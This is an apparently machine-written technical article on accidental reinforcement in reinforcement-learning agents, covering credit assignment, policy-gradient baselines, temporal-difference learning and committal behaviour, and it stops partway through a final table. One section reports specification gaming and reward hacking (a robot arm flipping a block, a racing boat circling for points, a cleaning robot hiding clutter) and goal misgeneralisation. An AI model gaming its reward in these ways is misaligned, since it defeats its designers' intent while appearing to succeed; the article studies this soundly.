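# Accidental reinforcement in game-playing agents: how chance rewards teach useless behaviour

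## What accidental reinforcement is

Accidental reinforcement occurs when an agent becomes more likely to repeat an action because a reward happened to follow it, even though the action did not cause the reward. In a small invented game, for example, a program can make a character jump, step left, step right or stand still. The game adds 10 points every 100 time steps, whatever the character does. The program starts by choosing actions at random, and the character happens to be jumping when the first 10 points arrive. The learning rule uses only the record of actions and points, so it makes jumping slightly more likely. The character then jumps more often, which makes a jump more likely to come just before the next 10 points. After enough training, the character may jump constantly, even though jumping earns no points.

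Researchers call a stable habit formed by accidental reinforcement a superstition, whether it appears in an animal, a person or a program. They use the word to describe the behaviour, without implying that the learner believes anything.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The program in the example learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it acts, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards the behaviour that earned more. The program is called the agent, and the game is its environment. At each step the environment is in some state (where the character stands, how far the timer has run), the agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, which may be zero or negative. *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs (Plaat, 2026), describes the agent's task as learning a policy, the rule that links states to actions. A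 policy can fix one action for each state or give every action a probability. In the jumping game, each of the four actions starts with a probability of one in four, and the first 10 points slightly raise the probability of jumping.

What the agent tries to make large is the return, the sum of rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, 10 points that arrive five steps after a jump add about 5.9 to the return that follows the jump, while 10 points that arrive twenty steps after it add about 1.2. Discounting therefore gives most of the credit to whatever the agent did last, as *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) points out, even if that action did not cause the reward.

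Credit assignment, which Marvin Minsky described in 1961, is the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a reward. It is hard in games because, as Plaat notes, most of them give a reward only at the end, so the agent has to judge a long string of moves from one win or loss.

Many learning methods do not try to find out which action caused a reward. Policy gradient methods, for example, make each sampled action more or less likely in proportion to the return that followed. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, compare this with the fallacy *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, "after it, therefore because of it". In their example, Alice, who is new in town, plays football badly but wins because her teammate Megan is very good. If a win counts as +1, the update makes everything Alice did more likely,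 including her mistakes. Comparing the win with the result Alice expected does not fix this. She did not know how good Megan was and put the chance of winning at about half, so the win is still better than she expected.

Mesnard and colleagues add that this crude rule is correct on average. The luck cancels out over a great many matches and teammates. The errors arise because any learner plays only a limited number of matches.

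### Four sources of a false link

An agent can form a false link between behaviour and reward in four ways, and they respond differently to further training.

The simplest cause of accidental reinforcement is coincidence in a small sample. Suppose a game gives 10 points at random in half of all rounds, and the agent has jumped in two rounds and stood still in two. There is a one in sixteen chance that both jumping rounds earned points and neither of the others did, which would make jumping look like a sure way to score. With ten rounds of each kind, the chance of such a clean split drops below one in a million.

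Game developers met this problem in Ubisoft's *Roller Champions* project. Teammates shared every reward, and a team was penalised whenever its opponents earned one, so an agent's score often changed because of what other players did. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020) describes the agents as "susceptible to superstition" for this reason. The developers enlarged the batch, the amount of recorded play used in each update, which is the natural remedy if the problem is a small sample.

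A reward that arrives on a timer is harder to average away. The timer's 10 points always come, so an agent that already jumps most of the time will jump before nearly every reward, and more play of the same sort adds more pairings. The agent can learn that jumping doesn't cause the reward only if it sometimes stands still and gets the points anyway. Psychologists call this "adventitious reinforcement", which Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, traces to B. F. Skinner's interpretation of his pigeons' behaviour. Researchers later disputed that interpretation on the basis of further experiments.

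The agent's own habits can also create a link between an observation and reward. Suppose a door in the game pays 10 points to a character who carries a key, and the agent always fetches the key and then takes the upper path. Because the character always has the key when it is on the upper path, the agent can stop checking for the key and act on its position alone. This works until something pushes the character onto the upper path without the key, and it walks up to a locked door. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding. As training narrows the agent's behaviour to a few routes, observations that have no general bearing on reward begin to predict it.

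The remaining source is a regularity in the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agents learned to run to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment with more varied coin positions in training, and the resulting agents coped when the coin moved. The problem also occurs outside arcade games. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports that language-model agents learned to choose a software tool from superficial cues in the prompt when those cues accompanied the task in training.

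In the strict sense, reinforcement is accidental only if the behaviour contributes nothing to the reward, even during training. Only coincidence and the clock meet this condition. The agent that reads its position instead of checking for the key does open the door on its usual route, and the agent that runs to the right does get the coin, so both behaviours earn their reward in training. The problem is that each is guided by a feature that stops being reliable elsewhere. Usage is looser than this. Steele lists "spurious correlation" as a synonym for the superstition experiment, although a spurious correlation, a statistical link that does not reflect cause and effect, can come from any of the four sources.

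### Reward hacking, goal misgeneralisation and the intervention test

People who see an agent do something odd for points often explain it in one of two other ways. One is reward hacking, in which the agent's behaviour really causes the measured reward to rise but defeats the designer's purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses the term in its title for much the same thing. In one of its examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over. In another, a boat in the game CoastRunners circled for bonus points instead of finishing its race. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and so hides things in the wrong cupboards.

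*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates a formal definition of hackability in terms of two reward functions. The true reward captures what the designer wants, and the proxy is what the agent receives. The pair is hackable if the proxy ranks some policy strictly higher than another while the true reward ranks it strictly lower. A policy that hops on the timer's platform does not fit this description, since the proxy ranks it no higher than a policy that stands still.

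Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues something that merely coincided with the intended goal in training. It can happen even when the reward is exactly right, which is how Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) distinguish it from specification gaming in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*. Langosco and colleagues make competence part of the definition. They compare two explanations of the agent's recorded play in the new environment, one in which it pursues some reward and one in which it is an arbitrary program with no goal. If the first fits better and the true reward is still low, the goal has misgeneralised. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* notes that this leaves open how low the reward must be.

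These cases are hard to sort by whether the task specification or the learning algorithm is at fault. Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to a badly specified task rather than to a flaw in the algorithm. But they count the choice of training environment as part of the specification, so a coin that always lies at the right-hand end of the level is a specification error too. Arguably, so is a timer that gives points regardless of what the agent does.

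An experiment separates the cases more cleanly. The researcher changes the behaviour, holds everything else fixed, and checks whether the reward changes, first in training and then in new situations. The idea comes from work on causation. Mesnard and colleagues ask what would have happened had the agent acted differently with all else the same, and Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, require any sound method to give zero credit to an action that did not cause the outcome. Games suit this test because a researcher can save the state of the game, together with the seed that fixes its random events, and run the same stretch with and without the jump. If the random events can't be fixed, the researcher has to compare averages over many rounds instead.

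Here is the test on three variants of the invented game. The new levels keep the scoring rules of the training levels.

| Variant of the game | What the agent learns | Behaviour removed in training | Behaviour removed in new levels | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A timer adds 10 points every 100 steps | To hop on the spot | Score unchanged | Score unchanged | Superstition |
| The designer wants the character to reach an exit, and pays 10 points per landing as a sign of progress | To hop on the spot | Points stop | Points stop | Reward hacking |
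| A coin is worth 10 points and hangs above a red flag in every training level, but elsewhere in new ones | To run to the flag and jump | Agent misses the coin | Score unchanged, or higher if the agent goes to the coin instead | Goal misgeneralisation |

The hopping looks identical in the timer variant and the landing variant, so video of the agent could not tell them apart.

The test's result depends on what replaces the behaviour. If the agent stands still instead of jumping, it still earns the timer's points, but if it walks off the platform, the game might end. Li and colleagues make this choice explicit by measuring each action against a stated baseline policy, which can be random play, a fixed reference policy, or the agent's own usual behaviour. The test also cannot separate reward hacking from skill, because both raise the score. Telling them apart requires knowing what the designer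 wanted, and even then the distinction can be unclear. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped block on the same spectrum as Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts in 2016, and concede that they have no objective way to tell desirable novelty from undesirable novelty.

### Why a useless habit can survive

Training often gives an agent no reason to drop a habit that earns nothing. In the timer game, an agent scores 100 points over 1,000 steps whether it hops throughout or never leaves the ground. The two policies have the same expected return, so on average no reward signal pushes the agent from one towards the other. The agent picked up the habit by chance, and if it loses the habit, that will also be by chance.

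Trying alternatives only partly solves the problem. Many agents explore by picking a random action in some fraction of steps, perhaps one in ten, and otherwise taking the action that has looked best so far. The character therefore stands still now and then, and the points keep coming. This corrects the agent's mistaken estimate that jumping is better, but it gives the agent no reason to stop jumping, because the two actions now look equally good.

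A penalty for the useless action changes this. If every jump loses a tenth of a point, an agent that jumps 500 times in those 1,000 steps finishes with 50 points instead of 100, and the reward now favours standing still. But a small penalty may not be enough. In *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) trained an agent that fell into a pointless routine while it waited for a delayed reward. Although the routine postponed the next reward, they saw "little pressure to move it away" from the habit. A penalty or delay can correct an agent only if the agent tries the better alternative often enough for the difference to show up in its returns.

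A harmless superstition also doesn't affect the score, which is what developers usually watch. They may notice it only when the surroundings change, for instance in a level with spikes above the platform, where the same hopping kills the character.

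## Theory: how a learning rule credits an action that did nothing

Minsky posed the credit-assignment problem in 1961 with chess and checkers programs in mind. In a phrase that Li and colleagues quote, he described the task as "distributing credit for success" among all the decisions behind a win. He considered simply dividing the credit equally, so that each of a million decisions would get a millionth. He thought this worked only where the decisions were largely independent of each other, and that machines built this way were weak problem-solvers.

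Minsky's example of failure was Friedberg's program-writing machine. It generated random programs of 64 instructions and ran each one on a simple task, such as computing the logical AND of two bits. After a success, it made every instruction in the program more likely to appear again in the same place, even if that instruction had contributed nothing. The machine learned some very simple tasks, but it took about a thousand times as long as pure chance would have. Minsky blamed credit assignment, arguing that instructions do useful work in groups, so reinforcing them one at a time was unlikely to help.

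### What the policy-gradient update does

Policy gradient methods also reinforce everything that came before a success, though they do so in a way that is correct on average. The basic method is REINFORCE, from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. After each episode (one complete game or round), it changes the policy by this rule:

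θ ← θ + α · Σₜ Gₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy, such as the weights of a neural network, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave to the action aₜ that the agent took in state sₜ at step t. The gradient ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to move θ to make that action more likely next time. It is multiplied by Gₜ, the return from step t onwards. Σₜ adds up these products over every step of the episode, and the step size α scales the whole update.

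The formula accounts for causation only by leaving out of Gₜ any rewards from before step t, which the action at step t cannot have caused. Gₜ includes all later rewards, whether or not the action caused them. If the agent jumps, fires a shot and pauses, and then 10 points arrive, the rule weights the update for each of the three actions by a return that includes those 10 points, possibly discounted for delay.

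Williams showed that updates of this kind follow the gradient of expected reward, which is the direction of steepest improvement. For an action that does nothing, the expected update is zero. Whatever the agent picks in that state, the return is the same on average, so the average return factors out and leaves the average of the direction terms:

Σₐ π(a | s) · ∇ log π(a | s) = Σₐ ∇ π(a | s) = ∇ 1 = 0

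The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes the others less likely by the same total. The pushes therefore cancel when averaged over all the actions the agent might have sampled. But in a real episode the agent samples only one action at each step, and nothing offsets the push that action gets.

### A worked example with two equal actions

Suppose a game gives 1 point per round whether the character jumps or stands still. The policy keeps a score for each action and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which for two actions depends only on the gap d between the scores:

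probability of jumping = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

The gap between the two actions' scores starts at 0, so each action has a probability of 50%. With a step size of 1, a reward of 1 and no baseline, the update raises the sampled action's score by 1 − p, where p is that action's current probability, and lowers the other score by the same amount. The gap therefore moves by 2(1 − p) in favour of the action the agent just took.

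Suppose the agent jumps in the first round. The gap rises from 0 to 1, and the probability of jumping rises from 50% to 73%. If the agent jumps again in the second round, the gap grows by another 0.54 and the probability reaches 82%. If it stands still instead, the gap falls by 1.46 and the probability drops to 39%.

The agent has a 73% chance of making the small move and a 27% chance of making the large one. Since 0.73 × 0.54 and 0.27 × 1.46 both come to 0.39, the two moves balance and the expected change in the gap is zero, as the general result requires. But no sequence of two rounds brings the agent back to 50%. Although the choice makes no difference in this game, the agent ends up jumping 82%, 61%, 39% or 18% of the time.

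Subtracting a baseline b from the return means the update uses Gₜ − b in place of Gₜ. Setting b = 1 fixes this example completely, because the reward minus the baseline is 0 and the probabilities stay at 50%. With b = 0.9, one jump raises the probability of jumping only to 52.5%. Chung, Thomas and colleagues point out in *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) that the expected update is the same for every value of b, because b multiplies direction terms that average to zero. The baseline still matters a great deal in a single run. If it is too low, the agent raises the probability of nearly any action it samples, and under some update rules this can lock it permanently onto a worse action.

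A baseline removes only the predictable part of the reward. Suppose the game tosses a coin each round and gives 0 or 2 points, again regardless of the action. The average reward is still 1, so 1 is still the natural baseline, but now every reward is either 1 above or 1 below it. After a single jump, the probability of jumping goes to 73% if the game gave 2 points and to 27% if it gave 0.

### One useful decision among twenty

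Real episodes contain many decisions, and most of them may be irrelevant to any particular reward. Suppose an episode consists of twenty yes-or-no decisions, with each option starting at a probability of 50%. One decision is whether to open a door. The agent earns 1 point only if it opens the door, and the other nineteen decisions have no effect. With a step size of 1 and no baseline, a single successful episode raises the probability of all twenty chosen options to 73%, so the policy then favours the nineteen that did nothing as strongly as it favours opening the door.

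More episodes separate the door from the irrelevant decisions. Half the episodes succeed, and each success moves the door's gap by 1 in the right direction, so the average push on the door is 0.5 per episode. An irrelevant decision gets an average push of 0, but its push in a single episode has a standard deviation of √½, or about 0.71. The pushes on different irrelevant decisions are uncorrelated, so their variances add. The combined push on all nineteen has a typical size of √(19 × ½), or about 3.1, which is about six times the useful push. This noise grows with the square root of the number of irrelevant decisions, so an episode with 76 of them would have twice as much.

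A baseline of 0.5 also helps here. A success now counts as +0.5 and a failure as −0.5. The door's gap moves by 0.5 in the right direction every time, because a failure makes leaving the door shut less likely. The gap for each irrelevant decision still moves by 0.5 in a random direction, and the combined noise falls to about 2.2.

The other remedy is to average the update over a batch of N episodes before changing the policy. This leaves the expected update for the door action unchanged and divides the noise by the square root of N. The figures below use the baseline of 0.5.

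| Episodes in the batch | Push on the door decision | Typical push on one irrelevant decision | Combined push on all nineteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.18 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.09 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 400 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.11 |

At 25 episodes the useful push just exceeds the combined noise. Returns diminish quickly after that, because halving the noise takes four times as many episodes.

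In a small batch, an irrelevant decision can also line up with the results in every episode by chance, and so receive as much credit as the door. With four episodes, there is a 92% chance that this happens to at least one of the nineteen irrelevant decisions. With ten episodes, the chance is about 4%. The larger batches in Ubisoft's *Roller Champions* project were therefore a sensible remedy, although rewards that depended on other players would have made the returns noisier than in this example.

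A smaller step size has much the same effect as a larger batch. As long as the probabilities change little along the way, a hundred single-episode updates with a step size of 0.01 move the door's gap by about 0.5 in total and each irrelevant gap by about 0.05, which matches one update with a step size of 1 on a batch of 100. Accidental reinforcement is weaker when the agent plays more episodes per unit of change in its policy, so a developer who wants fast learning from few games has to accept more of it.

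### Temporal differences and credit by recency

Value-based methods learn to predict returns, and they spread credit differently. Minsky's article described an early version, Arthur Samuel's checkers program. The program evaluated a position directly, evaluated it again by looking several moves ahead, and used the sign of the difference to correct itself. It could therefore learn at every move instead of waiting for the end of the game.

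Temporal-difference learning works by a similar comparison. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the return it can expect from each state, and after every step it computes an error:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The first two terms are the reward that just arrived and the discounted prediction from the new state. The last term is what the agent predicted one step earlier. If δₜ is positive, the result was better than predicted, and the agent raises V(sₜ). Methods that combine a policy with value estimates also use this positive δₜ to make the latest action more likely.

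In the jumping game from the previous section, where 10 points arrive every 100 steps, the result depends on whether the agent can see the timer. If it can, it learns a V(s) that rises steadily as the reward approaches, so the points are expected when they arrive. δₜ is then 0, and the jump just before the points earns no credit.

Suppose instead that the timer is hidden and the screen always looks the same, so the agent can hold only one estimate for all moments. With γ at 0.99, that estimate settles at 10, the discounted sum of an average of 0.1 points per step. On each step without points δₜ is −0.1, and on the step with points it is 9.9. The errors cancel over a full cycle of 100 steps, so jumping still gains nothing on average. But however long training lasts, every reward produces a large positive error, which strongly reinforces whatever the agent was doing at that moment.

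A one-step error updates only the latest state or action, but eligibility traces let it update earlier ones too. *Eligibility traces* (2019), a set of study notes, describes the trace as a short-term memory kept alongside the long-term weights. In its simplest form, each state or action has a trace that goes up by 1 when it occurs and shrinks by a factor of γλ at every step after that, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. The agent applies each error to every state or action in proportion to its trace. Only the latest step gets credit at λ = 0, while setting λ to 1 amounts to learning from complete returns, as REINFORCE does. According to the notes, values in between often work better than either extreme.

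Modern policy-gradient programs use the same weighting. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Li and colleagues build on, estimates the advantage of an action by adding up later errors with the weights 1, γλ, (γλ)² and so on. An error ten steps after an action is multiplied by (γλ)¹⁰.

This weighting gives recent actions more credit whether or not they caused the outcome, which misleads the agent when effects are slow. Suppose a character fires at a distant target, the shot takes twenty steps to land, and the character jumps one step before the hit. With γ at 0.99 and λ at 0.9, the shot gets about 10% of the error at the moment of impact and the jump gets 89%, so the useless jump gets about nine times as much credit as the shot that scored.

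If the agent can see the projectile, the value estimates gradually correct this. States with a shot in flight towards a target come to have high values because points reliably follow them. The hit then produces no prediction error, so the jump gets no credit, while firing immediately produces a positive error because it leads from an ordinary state to a valuable one. If the projectile is invisible or leaves the screen, firing leads to a state that looks like any other, and the more recent jump keeps getting the larger share of the credit.

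Even when an agent can see every state, learning from samples can lead it to credit an action for a lucky reward. Li and colleagues built a small test in which the first action leads to one of two branches. On the "Skill" branch the last action decides whether the reward is 1 or 0, while on the "Luck" branch a coin toss decides. The exact advantage, calculated from true expected values, correctly gives the last action on the Luck branch zero credit, since both options there are worth 0.5 and so is the average. But an agent that plays the Luck branch once and wins gets a reward of 1 against a prediction of 0.5, and credits its last action with the extra 0.5. The exact advantage also has a weakness in this test, because under random play both branches are worth 0.5 and the first action gets no credit for choosing Skill. Methods that estimate causal credit directly try to fix both faults.

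### Taking the largest estimate for the best action

Q-learning, a common value-based method, stores an estimate Q(s, a) for each action in each state. When it updates the estimate for one action, it uses the highest estimate among the actions in the next state as that state's value. This introduces an error called maximisation bias. Each estimate may be right on average, but the largest of several noisy estimates is usually too high, because it tends to be one that chance has raised.

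A textbook example has two states. From the first state, the agent can go right, which ends the game with a reward of 0, or left, which leads to the second state, also with a reward of 0. In the second state it chooses among many actions, each of which ends the game with a random reward that averages −0.1 and has a standard deviation of 1. Going left therefore loses 0.1 on average, whatever the agent does next. Yet early in training, a Q-learning agent goes left much more often than right.

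If the second state has ten actions and the agent averages the rewards from each, the highest estimate after one try of each action is about 1.44 on average, although every action is really worth −0.1. After 100 tries of each, it is still about 0.05, which is enough to make left look better than right. It falls below zero only after roughly 240 tries of each. The bias grows with the number of actions and with the noise, so a game with many pointless moves offers more chances for one of them to look good.

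Double Q-learning reduces the problem by keeping two sets of estimates learned from separate experience. The agent uses one set to pick the action that looks best and the other to estimate its value. Luck in the first set doesn't affect the errors in the second, so the value is no longer inflated. If all ten actions are equally good, the agent will still settle on whichever happened to do well, but its estimate of that action's value will be more realistic.

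Further play also helps. The agent keeps returning to the overrated action, collects ordinary rewards from it, and lowers the estimate.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

An agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded play cannot make that correction, because it cannot try anything for itself. Researchers call this offline reinforcement learning and use it where experiments are costly or dangerous, as in medicine or driving. If the only recorded use of an action happened to precede a high score, the agent cannot repeat the action to check whether it caused the score.

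Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, separate this problem from the other reasons why such an agent falls short of the best policy. Their analysis is simplest for a single choice with no later consequences. Let μ(a) be the true average reward of action a and μ̂(a) its average in the dataset. Let â be the action the agent picks, which is the one with the highest μ̂, and a* the action that is really best. Then

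loss ≤ [μ̂(â) − μ(â)] + [μ(a*) − μ̂(a*)]

The loss is the reward the agent gives up by picking â instead of a*. The first bracket is how much the agent overestimates â. Its average can be well above zero, since the agent picked â because its estimate was high. The second bracket is the error in the estimate for the best action, a*, which averages zero because luck in the data does not affect which action is truly best.

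Jin and colleagues call the first bracket the spurious correlation and the second the intrinsic uncertainty. (The full version has a third term for imperfect optimisation, which cannot increase the loss if the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate.) They use "spurious correlation" more narrowly than usual, to mean the correlation between the agent's policy and the errors in its estimates, both of which come from the same data. If the agent chose its policy independently of those errors, the first term would also average zero.

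Uneven data make the term large. Suppose the dataset contains 100 tries of a good action with a true average reward of 0.5 and one try of a useless action with a true average of 0, and each reward has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate for the good action will be close to 0.5, but the estimate for the useless one is a single noisy reward. In 31% of such datasets, the useless action gets the higher estimate, and the agent adopts it permanently because of one lucky try. Jin and colleagues note that longer tasks make the problem worse, because it is harder to gather enough examples of every action in every state.

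They subtract a penalty from each estimate, larger where the data are thinner, and then choose the action with the highest penalised estimate. This reverses a common practice in ordinary reinforcement learning, where agents often add a bonus to rarely tried actions to encourage exploration. An agent that can explore will soon find out if an estimate was too optimistic by trying the action, which an offline agent cannot do.

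In the example, a reasonable penalty is twice the standard error, so the penalty is 0.2 for the good action and 2 for the useless one. This lowers the chance that the useless action scores higher from 31% to about 1%, because its single reward would have to be exceptionally high.

Jin and colleagues prove a general guarantee for tasks with many steps. The penalty must, with high probability, be at least as large as the estimation error for every action in every state. When it is, the penalised estimates never exceed the true values, so the spurious-correlation term cannot add to the loss. The remaining loss is at most twice the total penalty along the path that the best policy would take, so lucky rewards elsewhere in the dataset no longer matter. The proof assumes that the recordings come from the same environment the agent will face, but they don't have to cover it well. *False Correlation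 Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also uses pessimism to remove spurious correlations from the loss.

Pessimism can also make an agent choose worse, as it does if the numbers in the example are swapped. With one try of the good action and 100 of the useless one, an agent that goes by the raw averages picks the good action 69% of the time. The pessimistic agent picks it only 10% of the time, because one try is not enough to overcome the penalty. Jin and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this kind of loss altogether, since the dataset contains too little information about the best action.

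Pessimism also doesn't remove habits that don't lower the score. If two actions are equally good, the one with more examples in the dataset gets a smaller penalty. Suppose the recordings come from players who hopped on the spot while they waited for the timer's 10 points. Standing still would have earned the same, but it hardly appears in the data, so its penalty is larger and the agent will probably learn to hop.

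## Theory: when a chance preference becomes permanent

Larger batches and further play reduce accidental reinforcement by adding evidence. But an agent that learns from its own play also determines what evidence it gets. If luck raises the probability of one action, the agent takes that action more often and the others less often, so it has fewer chances to discover that another is better. In the extreme case, it never tries the better action again, and the mistake becomes permanent.

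Theorists mostly study this loop in bandits, which are games where the agent repeatedly chooses from the same set of actions. Each action has its own average reward, and no choice affects later rounds. Bandits therefore leave out delayed rewards and changing situations, but they are simple enough for researchers to prove whether an agent can get stuck.

### A rule that can settle on the worse action

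The plain policy-gradient update shrinks as the agent becomes more certain, because the factor 2(1 − p) from the earlier jumping example approaches zero as p approaches 1. This keeps the agent from committing too fast, but it also slows the final stage of learning.

The natural policy gradient removes the slowdown. It measures the size of an update by how much the policy changes, rather than by how much the underlying scores change. For a softmax policy, this amounts to dividing by the probability of the sampled action:

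score of a ← score of a + α · (r − b) / π(a)

As before, α is the step size, r the reward and b the baseline. An agent that could calculate the exact gradient would reach the best action much faster this way, but one that has to learn from samples can get stuck on a worse action.

Chung and colleagues show this in a bandit where one action always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. They set the baseline to −1, and subtracting this baseline from the rewards gives +2 for the better action and +1 for the worse one. Because both values are positive, the agent becomes more likely to repeat whichever action it takes, which they call committal behaviour.

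With a step size of 0.5 and an even start, one try of the worse action cuts the probability of the better one from 50% to 27%. Four tries of the worse action in a row cut it to 5.6%. A single try of the better action would then move the gap by about 18 in its favour, making the agent almost certain to choose correctly from then on, but the agent may never make that try. Multiplying the probabilities of the worse action across all rounds gives about a 24% chance that the agent picks it every time.

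The average update moves the gap by 0.5 towards the better action in every round, whatever the current policy. But as the agent chooses the better action less often, that average comes to depend on a very large but very unlikely correction, which some agents never receive.

In simulations, Chung and colleagues ran this bandit 100 times, for 200 rounds each, at three step sizes. The share of runs that settled on the worse action was 5% at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest. They also prove that the probability of choosing the worse action forever is above zero for any negative baseline and any fixed step size. If the starting gap d₀ is zero or favours the worse action, their Proposition 1 gives a lower bound:

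P(worse action forever) ≥ (1 − e^d₀) · (1 − e^(d₀ + αb))^(−1/(αb))

For d₀ = −1, α = 0.5 and b = −1, the bound is 0.632 × 0.777², or about 38%. The published derivation replaces a sum with an integral that can be slightly too small, so the bound is worth checking directly. Multiplying out the probabilities for this case gives about 48%, which is above the bound.

### Two baselines with the same variance

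Two baselines can give updates the same variance and still have opposite effects, so variance can't explain these failures, even though reducing it is the usual reason for using a baseline.

In the same bandit with an even start, the baseline with the least variance is 0.5. Baselines of −1 and 2 lie equally far from it and have equal variance in the first round. With a step size of 0.5, either one moves the gap by 2 towards the better action or by 1 towards the worse one, with equal probability. The difference is in which action triggers which move:

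| Baseline | After the better action | After the worse action |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 towards the better action | 1 towards the worse action |
| 2 | 1 towards the worse action | 2 towards the better action |

After an update towards the worse action, the agent has a 73% chance of choosing that action with either baseline. If it does, the low baseline makes the action even more likely, while the high baseline makes it less likely because the reward is below the baseline. But with a high baseline the agent may never settle on one action, because it lowers the probability of whichever action it tries.

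Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 solves the two-action problem, because taking either action then makes the better one more likely. With three actions, even the minimum-variance baseline can fail, as Chung and colleagues prove for rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. If the agent starts with equal probabilities, the minimum-variance baseline is about 0.57. The second action's reward is higher, so taking that action makes it more likely. As its probability approaches 1, the baseline falls towards 0.5, and its reward exceeds the baseline by more. The agent has a positive probability of taking it forever. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 has higher variance but guarantees that the agent learns the best action, because only that action's reward exceeds it. Choosing such a baseline requires knowing the rewards in advance.

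The proof shows that failure is possible but doesn't show that it is common. In 40 runs from equal starting probabilities, the minimum-variance baseline performed very well, and only a lower baseline produced failures. Some minimum-variance runs failed when the agent started with less than a 1% chance of choosing the best action.

The effect also appeared in a small maze of four rooms, where two nearby goals gave rewards of 0.3 and 0.6 and a distant one gave 1. With a baseline set 1 below the minimum-variance value, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Chung and colleagues gave the agent the exact value of every action, so chance in which actions it sampled was enough to cause this without any lucky rewards.

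They trace the problem to the agent using the same policy to act and to learn. They fix it by drawing actions from a separate policy that keeps trying every action, for instance by acting at random in a tenth of rounds, and reweighting the updates to correct for the difference between the two policies. They prove that the agent then converges on the best action with any bounded baseline.

### How fast an agent commits

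*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) measures committal behaviour by how quickly an action's probability would approach 1 if the agent sampled it in every round. If the total probability of all other actions shrinks like 1/t^κ after t rounds, the committal rate is κ.

The critical value is 1, which a short calculation makes plain. Let the chance of trying something else in round t be 1/(t + 1). The chance of never doing so in T rounds is then

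1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1)

This falls to zero, so the agent is certain to try something else eventually. If the chance is 1/(t + 1)² instead, the corresponding product approaches one half, so the agent has a 50% chance of repeating the same action forever.

Mei and colleagues prove that an algorithm can be guaranteed to reach the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action. Plain softmax policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1. With a reward of 1, a step size of 1 and no baseline, an agent that has jumped 100 times in a row has about a 0.5% chance of standing still next. That chance would be below one in 10⁴³ under the natural policy gradient. That method has an infinite committal rate, as does the related geometry-aware normalised gradient, which divides each gradient by its length. Both methods have a positive probability of settling on any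 action, however bad.

A low committal rate is not sufficient, since an algorithm that never changes its policy has a rate of zero and learns nothing. To approach the best action faster than 1/t, an algorithm has to commit quickly when that action keeps coming up. If it treats some worse action the same way, it will commit just as quickly to that one after an unlucky run. The result therefore implies a trade-off, because such an algorithm can't both be certain of reaching the best action and have a chance of converging faster than 1/t. (The theorem also assumes that taking the best action every time is the quickest way to make it more probable.) The trade-off does not apply if the algorithm has outside information about which actions are good, as with the baseline between 0.7 and 1.

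Mei and colleagues use this to explain why the results of practical methods vary so much with the random seed. They regard proximal policy optimisation (PPO) as a descendant of the natural gradient, and conclude that some seeds will unavoidably fail. This extrapolation is plausible, but they did not prove it for PPO itself. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy, and they leave open how such limits affect the result.

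A developer can manage the risk by training several agents and keeping the best. If each run has a 22% chance of failure, as in the worst of Chung and colleagues' simulations, the chance that five independent runs all fail is about one in 2,000.

### Using the policy's own average as the baseline

Developers usually set the baseline to an estimate of the current policy's average reward. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that this choice fixes the natural gradient, so that it reaches the best action with probability 1.

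In the three-action bandit with equal starting probabilities, the average reward and the minimum-variance baseline are both 0.57. Suppose chance then leads the agent to a policy that picks the second action 98% of the time and each of the others 1%. The minimum-variance baseline drops to 0.503, which is 0.197 below the second action's reward, so that action's probability keeps rising. If the baseline is the policy's average reward, it rises to 0.696, the margin is only 0.004, and the probability almost stops rising. The agent eventually tries the best action, whose reward is 0.304 above the average, and dividing by that action's small probability produces a large correction.

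The baseline works because it lowers the committal rate from infinity to 1. Lower variance cannot be the explanation, because the variance of these updates is unbounded with or without the baseline. The table compares the rules when rewards are positive and noise-free, and one action is strictly best.

| Update rule | Chance of trying anything else after t repeats of a worse action | Long-run result |
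|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient, no baseline | Falls about as fast as 1/t | Reaches the best action |
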